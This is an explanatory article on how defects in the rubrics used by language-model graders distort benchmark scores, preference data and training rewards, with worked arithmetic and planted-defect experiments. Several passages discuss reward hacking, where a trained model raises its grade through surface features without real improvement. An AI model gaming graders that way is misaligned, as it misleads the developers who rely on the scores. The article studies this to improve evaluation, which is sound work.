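# Rubric design defects in language-model graders and their effects on scores, preference data and trained models

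## How language-model graders use rubrics and what can be wrong with a rubric

In AI evaluation, a grader (also called a judge, verifier or autograder) is a large language model that scores or compares another model's outputs by following written instructions. These instructions form the rubric, which consists of a list of criteria, usually with weights, a scale for the verdicts, and a rule for combining the verdicts into one score. Researchers and developers use the grades to rank models on benchmarks, to label data for training new models, and directly as the reward during training, so a badly worded line in a rubric can affect all three.

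Rubrics are much older than language models. In schools, a holistic rubric gives an essay one overall mark, and an analytic rubric gives it a separate mark for each criterion. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, note that a holistic mark is faster to assign but less informative. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add a finer kind, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. Most of the rubrics discussed below are analytic, and many aim to be atomic.

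Rubrics spread through model evaluation and training in 2025 and 2026 because they extended reinforcement learning, which had worked well in mathematics and programming, to subjects such as medical advice, where software can't check an answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on rubric scores and reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, over training on a grader's 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives further motives: people can see why an answer scored as it did, and developers can choose what to reward and revise the criteria as the model improves. Language-model graders can also save time and money. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, found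 that its best grading method matched or beat non-expert humans in several cases at less than a thousandth of the time and money. It also found that grading each criterion separately did worse than giving the grader the whole rubric in one prompt, so the benefit of fine-grained rubrics remains uncertain.

### What the grader receives and returns

In pointwise grading, the grader receives the user's prompt, one answer, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, or gives a number on a scale. In pairwise grading, it receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Pairwise grading requires a second answer and doesn't measure how good either answer is, which is roughly why Dev and colleagues studied only pointwise grading.

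Pointwise graders differ in how much of the rubric they receive at once. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source program that sends each criterion in a separate call, so that a fluent style is less likely to affect the verdict on accuracy. Each call returns met, unmet or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two of explanation, and ordinary code adds up the results. Gunjal and colleagues tried both this method and an "implicit" one, in which the grader receives the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit scoring gave the strongest results overall in their training runs, but nobody can recompute such a score from its parts or see which criterion changed it.

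### An example rubric and its score

Suppose a user has had a sore throat and a fever for two days and asks whether to take some antibiotics left over from last winter. A developer might grade the answers with five criteria:

| Short name | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | The answer advises against taking the leftover antibiotics. | 4 |
| Warning | The answer tells the user to seek urgent care if breathing becomes difficult. | 3 |
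| Cause | The answer states that viruses cause most sore throats. | 1 |
| Pain relief | The answer suggests a remedy for the pain. | 1 |
| Length | The answer is at most 150 words long. | 1 |

The basic scoring formula, which Gunjal and colleagues also use, is:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Answer A is 120 words long and meets every criterion except the warning, so it scores (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.70. Answer B includes the warning but is 190 words long, so it scores (4 + 3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.90. A criterion's weight share is the fraction of the total points it controls. The warning has a weight share of 0.30, so changing the verdict on it changes the score by 0.30.

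Many rubrics also contain penalties, which are criteria with negative weights that describe faults, and researchers disagree on how to count them. If the example rubric also had a penalty of −2 for recommending a particular antibiotic, answer A would avoid it. Rao and Callison-Burch divide by the sum of the positive weights only, so answer A would still score 0.70. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault avoided and divide by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs, so answer A would score 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. An empty answer, which is short and names no drugs, would score 0.10 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second.

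### From score to ranking, preference pair and reward

The most direct use of rubric scores is to rank models. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, scores each case by dividing the total weight of the criteria met by the maximum positive score, then averages over all cases to get the model's result. Sorting these averages gives the ranking. A defect in one rubric has little effect on the average. A defect that recurs across hundreds of rubrics, perhaps because one model wrote them all from one prompt, shifts every model's score, but it changes the ranking only if it affects some models more than others.

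A preference pair takes more steps. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) sets out one pipeline in detail:

1. The model in training produces two answers to each prompt.
2. A larger model grades each answer on each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such grades. Where a small program can check the item exactly, they average in its result as well.
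3. They take the weighted mean over the items.
4. They keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item.
5. The higher-scoring answer becomes "chosen" and the lower-scoring one "rejected".

Direct preference optimization then trains the model to favour answers like the chosen one. With the example rubric, answer B is chosen and answer A is rejected. The label doesn't record the margin or the criterion that decided it. Because the filter checks items individually, one faulty item with a large gap can put a pair in the training set.

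The score can also be used directly as the reward, without first being turned into a label. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o-mini (a small, cheap OpenAI model) grade them, and updated the model being trained with GRPO, an algorithm that makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average. With this method, how far apart two scores are matters as well as which is higher. The model being trained also keeps producing new answers under the same rubric, so it has repeated chances to learn reward hacking, which means raising the score without the improvement that the score was meant to measure.

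### Breaking the example rubric

Each row below shows one change to the example rubric and the resulting grades for the same two answers. Both answers recommend a painkiller without giving a dose and discourage taking antibiotics without a prescription.

| Defect | Change to the rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Ambiguity | The warning becomes "gives suitable safety advice" | 0.70 or 1.00 | 0.90 |
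| Overlap | New criterion, weight 2: "discourages antibiotics without a prescription" | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Inconsistency | Pain relief becomes "gives the dose of a painkiller"; new criterion, weight 1: "gives no drug doses" | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Compound criterion ("all of") | Warning and cause merge, weight 4; an answer needs both | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Compound criterion ("at least one of") | Warning and cause merge, weight 4; an answer needs either | 1.00 | 0.90 |
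| Missing criterion | No warning criterion | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Misplaced weights | Warning and length swap weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Answer B is the one a doctor would presumably prefer. Answer A can come out ahead in four of the seven broken versions.

**Ambiguity** means that two reasonable readings of a criterion give different verdicts. "Suitable safety advice" could mean the advice to leave old pills alone, which answer A gives, or a sign of danger to watch for, which it lacks. It can also be unclear whether meeting a criterion is good or bad. Gunjal and colleagues give two sample rubrics in which a penalty item carries the weight −1. The medical item describes a fault (the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection). The chemistry item describes a virtue (the answer must not make a certain wrong assumption), so a literal grader would subtract a point for getting it right. For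 training they used positive weights and, by their account, positively phrased penalties. Under that convention, a literal grader would instead add a point when the medical answer left out the risks. Either way, a grader has to guess what the writer meant to score both items correctly. One of the prompts in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem by having a model rewrite every fault as a virtue, so that meeting a criterion is always good.

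**Overlap** means that two or more criteria reward or punish the same property. In the table, advice about antibiotics controls 6 points of 12 where it used to control 4 of 10. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical sample, about a dose of sodium bicarbonate, one item (weight 5) credits applying the dosing formula and another (weight 3) credits showing the steps of that calculation. Together they account for 8 of the 22 positive points. An answer that starts from the wrong formula probably loses both, though one could argue that showing the work deserves its own credit. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, told their expert rubric writers to put each claim in exactly one criterion for this reason. Criteria with different wording can also depend on one another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use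 Agents* (2026) describes how one early error then fails several later criteria and multiplies the penalty. It credits better rubric design alone with about half of its grader's gain in agreement, though it calls that evidence anecdotal.

**Inconsistency** means that two instructions cannot both be satisfied or give opposite verdicts on the same answer. With both dose criteria in place, no answer can score above 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. A task can also contradict its grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes a case at METR, an organization that tests AI agents on long tasks. In some tasks, the agent was instructed to reach a stated score, but the grading required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

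**A compound criterion** joins several requirements under one verdict. "All of" wording gives no credit to an answer that meets only some of them, while "at least one of" wording gives full credit to an answer that meets just one. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) split each compound criterion in HealthBench Professional, whose criteria physicians wrote and vetted, into equally weighted parts and had the same grader re-mark the same answers. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained them, and splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by about 19 points. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change. They also concede that splitting can introduce a defect when a physician meant "at least one of" literally, as they may when either of two drugs would do.

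**A missing criterion** means that an important requirement doesn't affect the score. It is easy to overlook because the criteria that are present are sound. Dixit and Hosseini had five language models look for missing criteria. For 89% of the HealthBench Professional conversations, at least three of the models reported one. The high rate may reflect the models' tendency to suggest additional requirements as much as real gaps in the physicians' rubrics, and no clinician checked the models' reports.

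**Misplaced weights** give more of the score to less important criteria. Aich and colleagues, who sort rubric failures into nine kinds, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics ranked their criteria contrary to a panel's votes on which were essential. The panel consisted of five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5, so the finding depends on a language model's judgment of what is essential. Weights also may not matter much in training. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on HealthBench questions, against 37.2% with the labels.

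### Grader errors and software faults

A grader can give a bad grade even when the rubric is sound. Graders tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt (position bias) or because it is longer (length bias), and Abdoli and colleagues add a preference for answers from the grader's own model family. Graders also misread rubrics. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists cases in which the grader overlooked a stated requirement or added one of its own. One grader accepted an answer in English because the user had written in English, instead of applying the rubric's rule. Another failed an answer about GitHub search filters because it did not explicitly call the filter a necessary measure.

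Mahmoud and colleagues test for grader errors and rubric defects separately. To find grader errors, they keep the rubric fixed and change the grader. On the same medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of verdicts, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. The rubric cannot explain that difference because both graders used the same one. To find rubric defects, they compare strong graders that have the rubric with strong graders that do not, and look for answers that only the graders with the rubric favour.

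Rubric defects are still hard to separate from grader errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 verdicts in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for meeting only some. Those are grader errors, but splitting the criteria into single requirements would have left less room for them. Whether 36% is a lot depends on how many of the criteria had several parts. Chen and colleagues divide the problems differently. They attribute position bias to the design of the prompt, because it persists when the grader is changed, and self-preference to the model, because it persists when the prompt is rewritten.

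Software faults are different from both, and published accounts often give one number for all three. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grading code rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, the score was 95%. Nobody measured the repairs separately, so the increase can't be used to estimate how much ambiguity lowered the score.

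### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistently a grade stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest check is to run the identical prompt again. The amount a grader's scores vary across these repeats is its rerun variation, and a change of wording counts as having an effect only if it moves scores by more than that. Validity is how well a grade measures what it is meant to measure.

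Studies of both usually begin by comparing verdicts. Suppose experts and a grader each judge the same 100 criteria:

| | Experts: met | Experts: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Grader: unmet | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of 100. But two parties who each handed out "met" at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% anyway. Kappa corrects for this:

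kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

Zero is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The false-positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the grader passes, which is 8 ÷ 20 = 40% here, even though agreement is 84%. The false-negative rate is the share of met criteria that it fails, 8 ÷ 80 = 10%. Some papers use the same names for shares of all verdicts, which would make both rates 8% here. Mahmoud and colleagues report shares of all verdicts. For GPT-4o-mini on science questions, their 19.8% false positives, 4.4% false negatives and 75.8% agreement add up to 100%.

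The same gap between agreement and kappa appears in a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which two graders judging reports from AI research systems had 78.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.53. Finding faults in rubrics is harder for models than applying them. The models that Dixit and Hosseini used agreed well on whether answers met the criteria (kappa 0.74 to 0.88) but poorly on which criteria were defective (0.08 to 0.30, depending on the defect).

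High agreement between graders is evidence only of reliability. If the example rubric lacked its warning criterion, every competent grader would give answer A a perfect score every time, and any two graders would agree on every verdict. Human experts using the same incomplete rubric would agree with them too, so comparing the graders with the experts would not reveal the missing warning.

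## What simple arithmetic predicts about each defect

A rubric score is a weighted sum, so we can calculate part of a defect's effect on it before running a grader. The derivations assume that every criterion gets a yes-or-no verdict and that ordinary code adds up the weights. They don't apply to implicit scoring, which has no separate verdicts.

### Ambiguity

Suppose the antibiotics criterion in the example rubric, which has a weight share of 0.4, read "deals properly with the leftover antibiotics". A strict grader would require advice against taking them. A lenient one would also accept "ask a pharmacist first". Take an answer that offers only the pharmacist advice, and let q be the probability that the grader reads the criterion leniently. With weight share s, the criterion adds s to the score with probability q and nothing otherwise:

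average contribution = sq

variance = s²q − (sq)² = s²q(1 − q)

For s = 0.4 and q = 0.5, the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2, which equals the gap between answers A and B under the sound rubric. The standard deviation is proportional to the share, so the same ambiguity in the length criterion (share 0.1) would give a standard deviation of only 0.05. If a cutoff turns the score into a pass or a fail, the ambiguity changes the result only when it moves the score across the cutoff.

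Averaging over many prompts reduces the variance but not the bias. Suppose each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations had one such criterion, and every answer met it under the lenient reading but not the strict one. If the grader picked a reading at random each time, the benchmark score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.003 (0.2 ÷ √5,000). But if the rubric's writer meant the strict reading, the score would also be about 0.2 too high. A grader that always read the criterion leniently would have no variance, and its score would be 0.4 too high.

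Rerunning the prompt can't expose that kind of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that repeated samples at one prompt measure only the randomness in how the model generates text. Gold labels, which are verdicts already known to be right, are needed to find where a grader errs and in which direction. The grader examined in the paper accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Five of its 130 question-specific checklist lines accounted for 25 of the grader's 85 errors.

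### Overlap

One fault tested by m criteria costs m times the points. Here is the example rubric with extra copies of the warning criterion, which answer A fails:

| Copies of the warning | Points answer A loses | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 6 of 13 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 9 of 16 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

With m copies of a criterion, the fraction of the score lost by failing it rises from s to ms ÷ (1 + (m − 1)s). This increase is less than m-fold because the copies also enlarge the total. The larger total is also why answer B, which breaks only the length limit, scores higher with the copies. If the scorer divides by the positive weights alone, copies of a penalty don't enlarge the total, so duplicating the −2 penalty would raise the deduction from 0.2 to 0.4. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions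 with weights from −10 to 10, ruled out redundant criteria in its instructions to experts so that no model is "penalized twice for the same mistake".

Related criteria can also give an answer credit it hasn't earned. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the plain weighted sum, which counts each criterion independently. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, an answer that applies the wrong formula but sets out its steps neatly could still get 3 of the 22 points. Lv and colleagues would multiply those 3 points by 0.2, their factor for a strong prerequisite, leaving 0.6. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, it scored 62.9 on HealthBench questions, compared with 56.7 using the plain sum and 54.6 when they withheld the dependent credit entirely. Withholding it entirely perhaps did worst because a single wrong verdict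 on the prerequisite then removes all the credit that depends on it.

Overlap also weakens one of the usual reasons for having many criteria, which is that errors on separate criteria should partly cancel. Suppose k criteria have equal weights, the error on each has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

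variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

Averaging five criteria leaves 20% of a single criterion's error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but 84% if every pair of errors has a correlation of r = 0.8. Adding more criteria with the same correlation barely helps, because the fraction never falls below r. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive the equivalent variance for the sum and call the case idealized, because real criteria have unequal weights and unequal correlations.

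The value of r for a real rubric is unclear. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations among five criteria over 210 attempts, the lowest of which was 0.45. With r at 0.45, the formula would leave 56% of the variance. But those are correlations between scores, and good answers tend to do well on every criterion, so the correlation between the grader's errors could be lower.

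A panel of k graders whose errors have a mean correlation of r is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine graders, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The ten graders in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeat ratings from one grader were equivalent to even fewer, between one and two independent ratings.

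### Inconsistency

If two criteria exclude each other, the highest possible score is 1 minus the smaller of their weight shares, so the two dose criteria cap the score at 10 ÷ 11. When their weights are equal, the contradiction does little harm to the ranking, because every answer either gives a dose or doesn't and so earns exactly one of the two points.

Unequal weights are worse because they favor one kind of answer over the other, though the rubric's writer may never have considered whether doses are desirable. If "gives no drug doses" is raised to weight 3, the total becomes 13. An otherwise perfect answer then scores 12 ÷ 13 = 0.92 without a dose and 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77 with one. Exchanging the two weights reverses the order.

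A rubric can leave the winner undecided even when its criteria don't strictly exclude each other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, and the other picks a single option in at most 12 words. If the two criteria the first answer meets are weighted 0.35 each and the two the second meets are weighted 0.15 each, the answers score 0.70 and 0.30. Exchanging the weights reverses the scores, so a rubric that lists the four criteria without weights doesn't determine a winner.

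Graders often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict and the rubric doesn't say how to weight them. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact verdicts on five criteria and told them to declare any conflict undecided and not to count majorities. With reasoning switched off, the models picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped favored the answer that won more criteria, which is equivalent to weighting the criteria equally. Models with reasoning switched on violated the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But models can't work out a missing weight by reasoning. When GPT-6.1-sol was given the answers themselves and no rule for trade-offs, it didn't state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

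### Compound criteria, missing criteria and weights

Suppose a compound criterion has several equally important parts. If each part is graded separately, an answer earns credit for the fraction it meets. "All of" wording can only lower that credit, and "at least one of" wording can only raise it. For example, if answers met each of three parts 80% of the time, independently, the average credit would be 51% under "all of", 80% for separate parts and 99% under "at least one of". When Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria, the changes they measured were in the predicted direction.

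A missing criterion is the extreme case of one with too little weight. An answer that fails only one criterion, with share s of the total weight, keeps 1 − s of the score. Aich and colleagues call this value "failure score retention" when the failed criterion is the essential one with the smallest share. If the advice against antibiotics and the warning are the essential criteria, retention equals answer A's score, which is 0.70 in the sound rubric, 0.90 with misplaced weights and 1.00 with no warning criterion.

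### Flipped labels and shrunken rewards

Suppose correct labels would favour the safer answer in 80% of preference pairs and the other answer in 20%, a margin of 0.6. If each label is then flipped at random with probability e = 0.1, the safer answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pairs, and the margin falls to 0.48. In general, random flips multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, so the labels still favour the correct side overall, though less strongly, as long as e is below one half.

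More data can make up for flipped preference labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) adjust direct preference optimization for a known flip rate e and prove a bound on the trained model's error that is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − 2e) and to 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of pairs. Matching the flip-free bound therefore takes 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, which is about 1.6 times as many at e = 0.1 and 25 times at e = 0.4. The proof covers a simplified class of models.

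Grades used directly as rewards shrink in much the same way. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write the expected reward as

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

where a is the false-positive rate, b is the false-negative rate and the true reward is 0 or 1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant a drops out and only the factor 1 − a − b remains. If the two rates both equal e, the factor is 1 − 2e again. The grader in the kappa example, with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, would halve the difference in reward between good and bad answers.

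*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same linear formula for benchmark pass rates, except that it keeps the constant a. With the same grader, a model that meets 50% of the criteria appears to meet 65%, and one that meets 95% appears to meet 87.5%, so a true gap of 45 points appears as 22.5. To correct for this, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends subtracting a from the observed rate and dividing the result by 1 − a − b.

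That correction works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. With Mistral Large as the grader, the factor 1 − a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, barely better than guessing. When Fiedler reused one set of error rates for both models, a corrected comparison was confidently negative although the true difference was positive.

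### Random and systematic error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grader's error random if it doesn't depend on the question or the answer once the correct verdict is fixed. A systematic error does depend on the question or the answer, for instance on whether the answer contains a certain word.

Averages can hide the difference completely. Suppose a rubric lacks a criterion for warnings and, in an extreme case, this reverses every label on the tenth of prompts where a warning matters:

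| | Margin, all pairs | Margin, affected tenth | Margin, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random flips, e = 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Missing criterion | 0.48 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of error flip 10% of the labels and leave an overall margin of 0.48. A model still learns that warnings are good when the flips are random, but it learns that they are bad when the criterion is missing, and a larger dataset only reinforces this. Real labels probably fall between these two cases. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors in preference data typically depend on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. The factor 1 − 2e then applies to each kind of prompt separately, and the learned preference reverses wherever e exceeds one half.

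The distinction between random and systematic error is the most important one in this section because the usual remedies (more prompts, more reruns, more pairs) reduce only random error. Rubric defects are mostly systematic because the rubric is a fixed text, so a duplicate criterion or a wrong weight shifts the score in the same direction for every answer it affects. Ambiguity is the exception, but only when the grader's interpretation varies from call to call.

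Some systematic errors are harmless. A grader that scored every answer 0.1 too high wouldn't change any rankings or preference labels. This may be why the reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) stayed stable when the researchers shifted the labels systematically. Random corruption did lower their performance, and their score on a benchmark fell from 0.804 to 0.722 as the share of corrupted labels rose from 25% to 75%.

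In training, the direction of a systematic error matters too. Egashira and colleagues taught small models to add decimals and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, since a model can drop a format that the checker wrongly rejects. Systematic false positives made progress stall or performance collapse, and the initial error rate didn't predict which. One faulty checker accepted near misses, and by about step 50 it was passing almost every wrong answer. The formula for the expected reward treats a and b as constants, but here the model's learning changed them.

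Even when errors are purely random, the arithmetic poorly predicts the size of their effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, even though the factor 1 − 2e was only 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the factor was 0.4 and the formula predicts slower learning at worst.

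## Experiments that plant known defects in rubrics

The formulas above predict which way a defect should shift a score. Researchers can test such predictions by damaging a rubric in a known way, keeping everything else fixed and measuring what changes. The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training and evaluation data. It builds on the company's taxonomy of rubric failures, RIFT (RubrIc Failure mode Taxonomy).

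### The nine failure modes of RIFT

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) published the first version, which had eight failure modes, in *RIFT*. Three experts wrote critiques of real rubrics, GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on them, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds and 85 rubrics. In a final check, pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64.

The current version, the *Hitchhikers Guide* by Aich and colleagues, has nine modes. It splits "misaligned or rigid" in two, adds misplaced weights, and drops "low signal", the mode in which a rubric gives good and bad answers nearly the same score. The table defines the nine modes and shows how each could affect the warning criterion in the example rubric ("The answer tells the user to seek urgent care if breathing becomes difficult").

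| Failure mode | Definition | The warning criterion with this defect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words have no objective standard | "The answer gives sensible safety advice" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact without a reference answer, source or procedure | "The answer lists the correct warning signs" |
| Non-atomic | One verdict covers several requirements | Merged with the cause criterion |
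| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | Deleted |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter or narrower than the prompt | "The last sentence tells the user to seek urgent care if breathing becomes difficult" |
| Redundant criteria | Two or more criteria score the same behavior | Joined by a paraphrase of itself |
| Hackability | An answer can reach a top score by inflating surface features | "The answer contains the words 'urgent care'" |
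| Misaligned | The criterion grades the wrong objective or assumes something false | "The answer explains how to book a routine check-up" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Points for lesser criteria can offset failing an essential one | Weight cut from 3 to 1, with the 2 points going to length |

Subjective language and ungrounded verification are both forms of ambiguity. Non-atomic criteria are compound criteria, and redundancy is overlap. None of the nine labels covers inconsistency. The annotation rules assign internal contradictions to a "Self-Contradictory" label, but it isn't one of the nine, and the experiment didn't plant any contradictions.

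### How the experiment worked

Aich and colleagues started with 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line work. For seven of the defects, a language model rewrote, merged or duplicated randomly chosen criteria and left the rest unchanged. For the other two, ordinary code deleted criteria and moved weights. The total weight of each rubric stayed the same.

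The researchers planted each of the eight text defects in about half of the criteria in each of 60 rubrics, producing 480 variants. For 15 of these rubrics, they also planted each defect at two other levels, in about a quarter and about three quarters of the criteria, adding 240 variants for a total of 720. Miscalibrated weighting leaves the text unchanged, so they tested it separately, on 105 variants of 35 rubrics.

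They then computed 17 quality signals for each damaged rubric and compared them with the signals for the clean original. Some signals are simple, such as the number of criteria. Others depend on ratings of how relevant each criterion is to the task, how much of the rubric covers the task's core subject, or how far criteria repeat each other. The signal that moved most was the content validity ratio, a measure that the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of N people votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is

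content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − N ÷ 2) ÷ (N ÷ 2)

With a panel of five, the ratio is 1 if all five vote for "essential", 0.2 if three do, and −1 if nobody does.

GPT-5.5 played all five panelists, so a falling ratio means that a language model rated the criteria as less essential. The personas were suited to each task. For a review of how paramedics handled heart attacks, they included an emergency medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. Three models from Anthropic and Google rescored the three defects with the largest drops and produced drops of similar size, so the result isn't specific to GPT-5.5.

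### Which defects the signals picked up

Three defects sharply lowered the content validity ratio. Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was −2.83 for hackability, −2.04 for rigid criteria and −1.85 for misaligned ones. Hackability lowered the ratio by an average of 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratio fell further as the researchers damaged more criteria, so it could help estimate how much of a rubric is affected. The drops were larger for GDPval's prose criteria than for Terminal-Bench's technical checklists (0.87 against 0.42 for rigid criteria).

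Ambiguity had little effect on the signals. For ungrounded verification, no signal had an absolute d above 0.32, and the effect didn't grow when more criteria were damaged. Subjective language lowered relevance only slightly. The panel voted on whether a criterion was essential, and a vague criterion about an essential subject presumably still seems essential. This is a serious gap for grading, because two graders can read a vague criterion differently even if everybody agrees that it belongs in the rubric.

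Having a model rewrite the rubrics probably explains little of the large drops by itself. The researchers compared damaged rubrics with untouched ones, not with harmlessly reworded ones, so the rewriting could in principle account for some of the change. But a model also rewrote the rubrics to add subjective language, and the signals hardly moved.

One signal, the average relevance rating, moved in the wrong direction. It rose when criteria were merged into compound ones (d = +1.50), and it rose further as more criteria were merged. A merged criterion covers more of the task, so a rater finds it more relevant, although it no longer allows partial credit. Aich and colleagues warn that a rubric-writing model rewarded for average relevance would drift toward compound criteria. They suggest always reporting the number of criteria alongside average relevance.

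The main result is that a simple linear classifier, given the changes in all 17 signals, correctly identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time on tasks it had not been trained on. A frontier model asked directly for the defect was right 56.7% of the time, and random guessing among the eight defects would be right 12.5% of the time.

The comparison favors the classifier because it received the change from the clean original, while the frontier model saw only the damaged rubric. When half of the criteria are affected, redundancy lengthens a rubric by about half, deletion shortens it by about half, and merging shortens it by about a quarter. Someone who knew only the change in length could recognize these three defects and guess among the other five, and would be right 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/5 = 50% of the time. An auditor without the clean original couldn't use the classifier in this form.

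### Weights and failure score retention

Aich and colleagues needed separate measures for misplaced weights. One is failure score retention, which is 1 minus the smallest weight share of any essential criterion. A criterion counts as essential if its content validity ratio is above zero, which requires at least three of five votes.

The paper's example is a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. The badly weighted rubric gives 5 points for the correct filename, 5 for reporting a certain error figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for recommending the freeze. A memo with no recommendation still scores 15 ÷ 16 = 0.94. The better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the filename. If only the recommendation is essential, a memo without it scores 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44.

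Retention can be high even when the weights are sound, because any long rubric scores high on it. The 60 expert rubrics averaged 0.95. Deleting half of their criteria removed 7.3 on average, so a typical rubric had about 14. With 14 equally weighted criteria, failing any one leaves 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93 of the score. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing different weightings of the same rubric.

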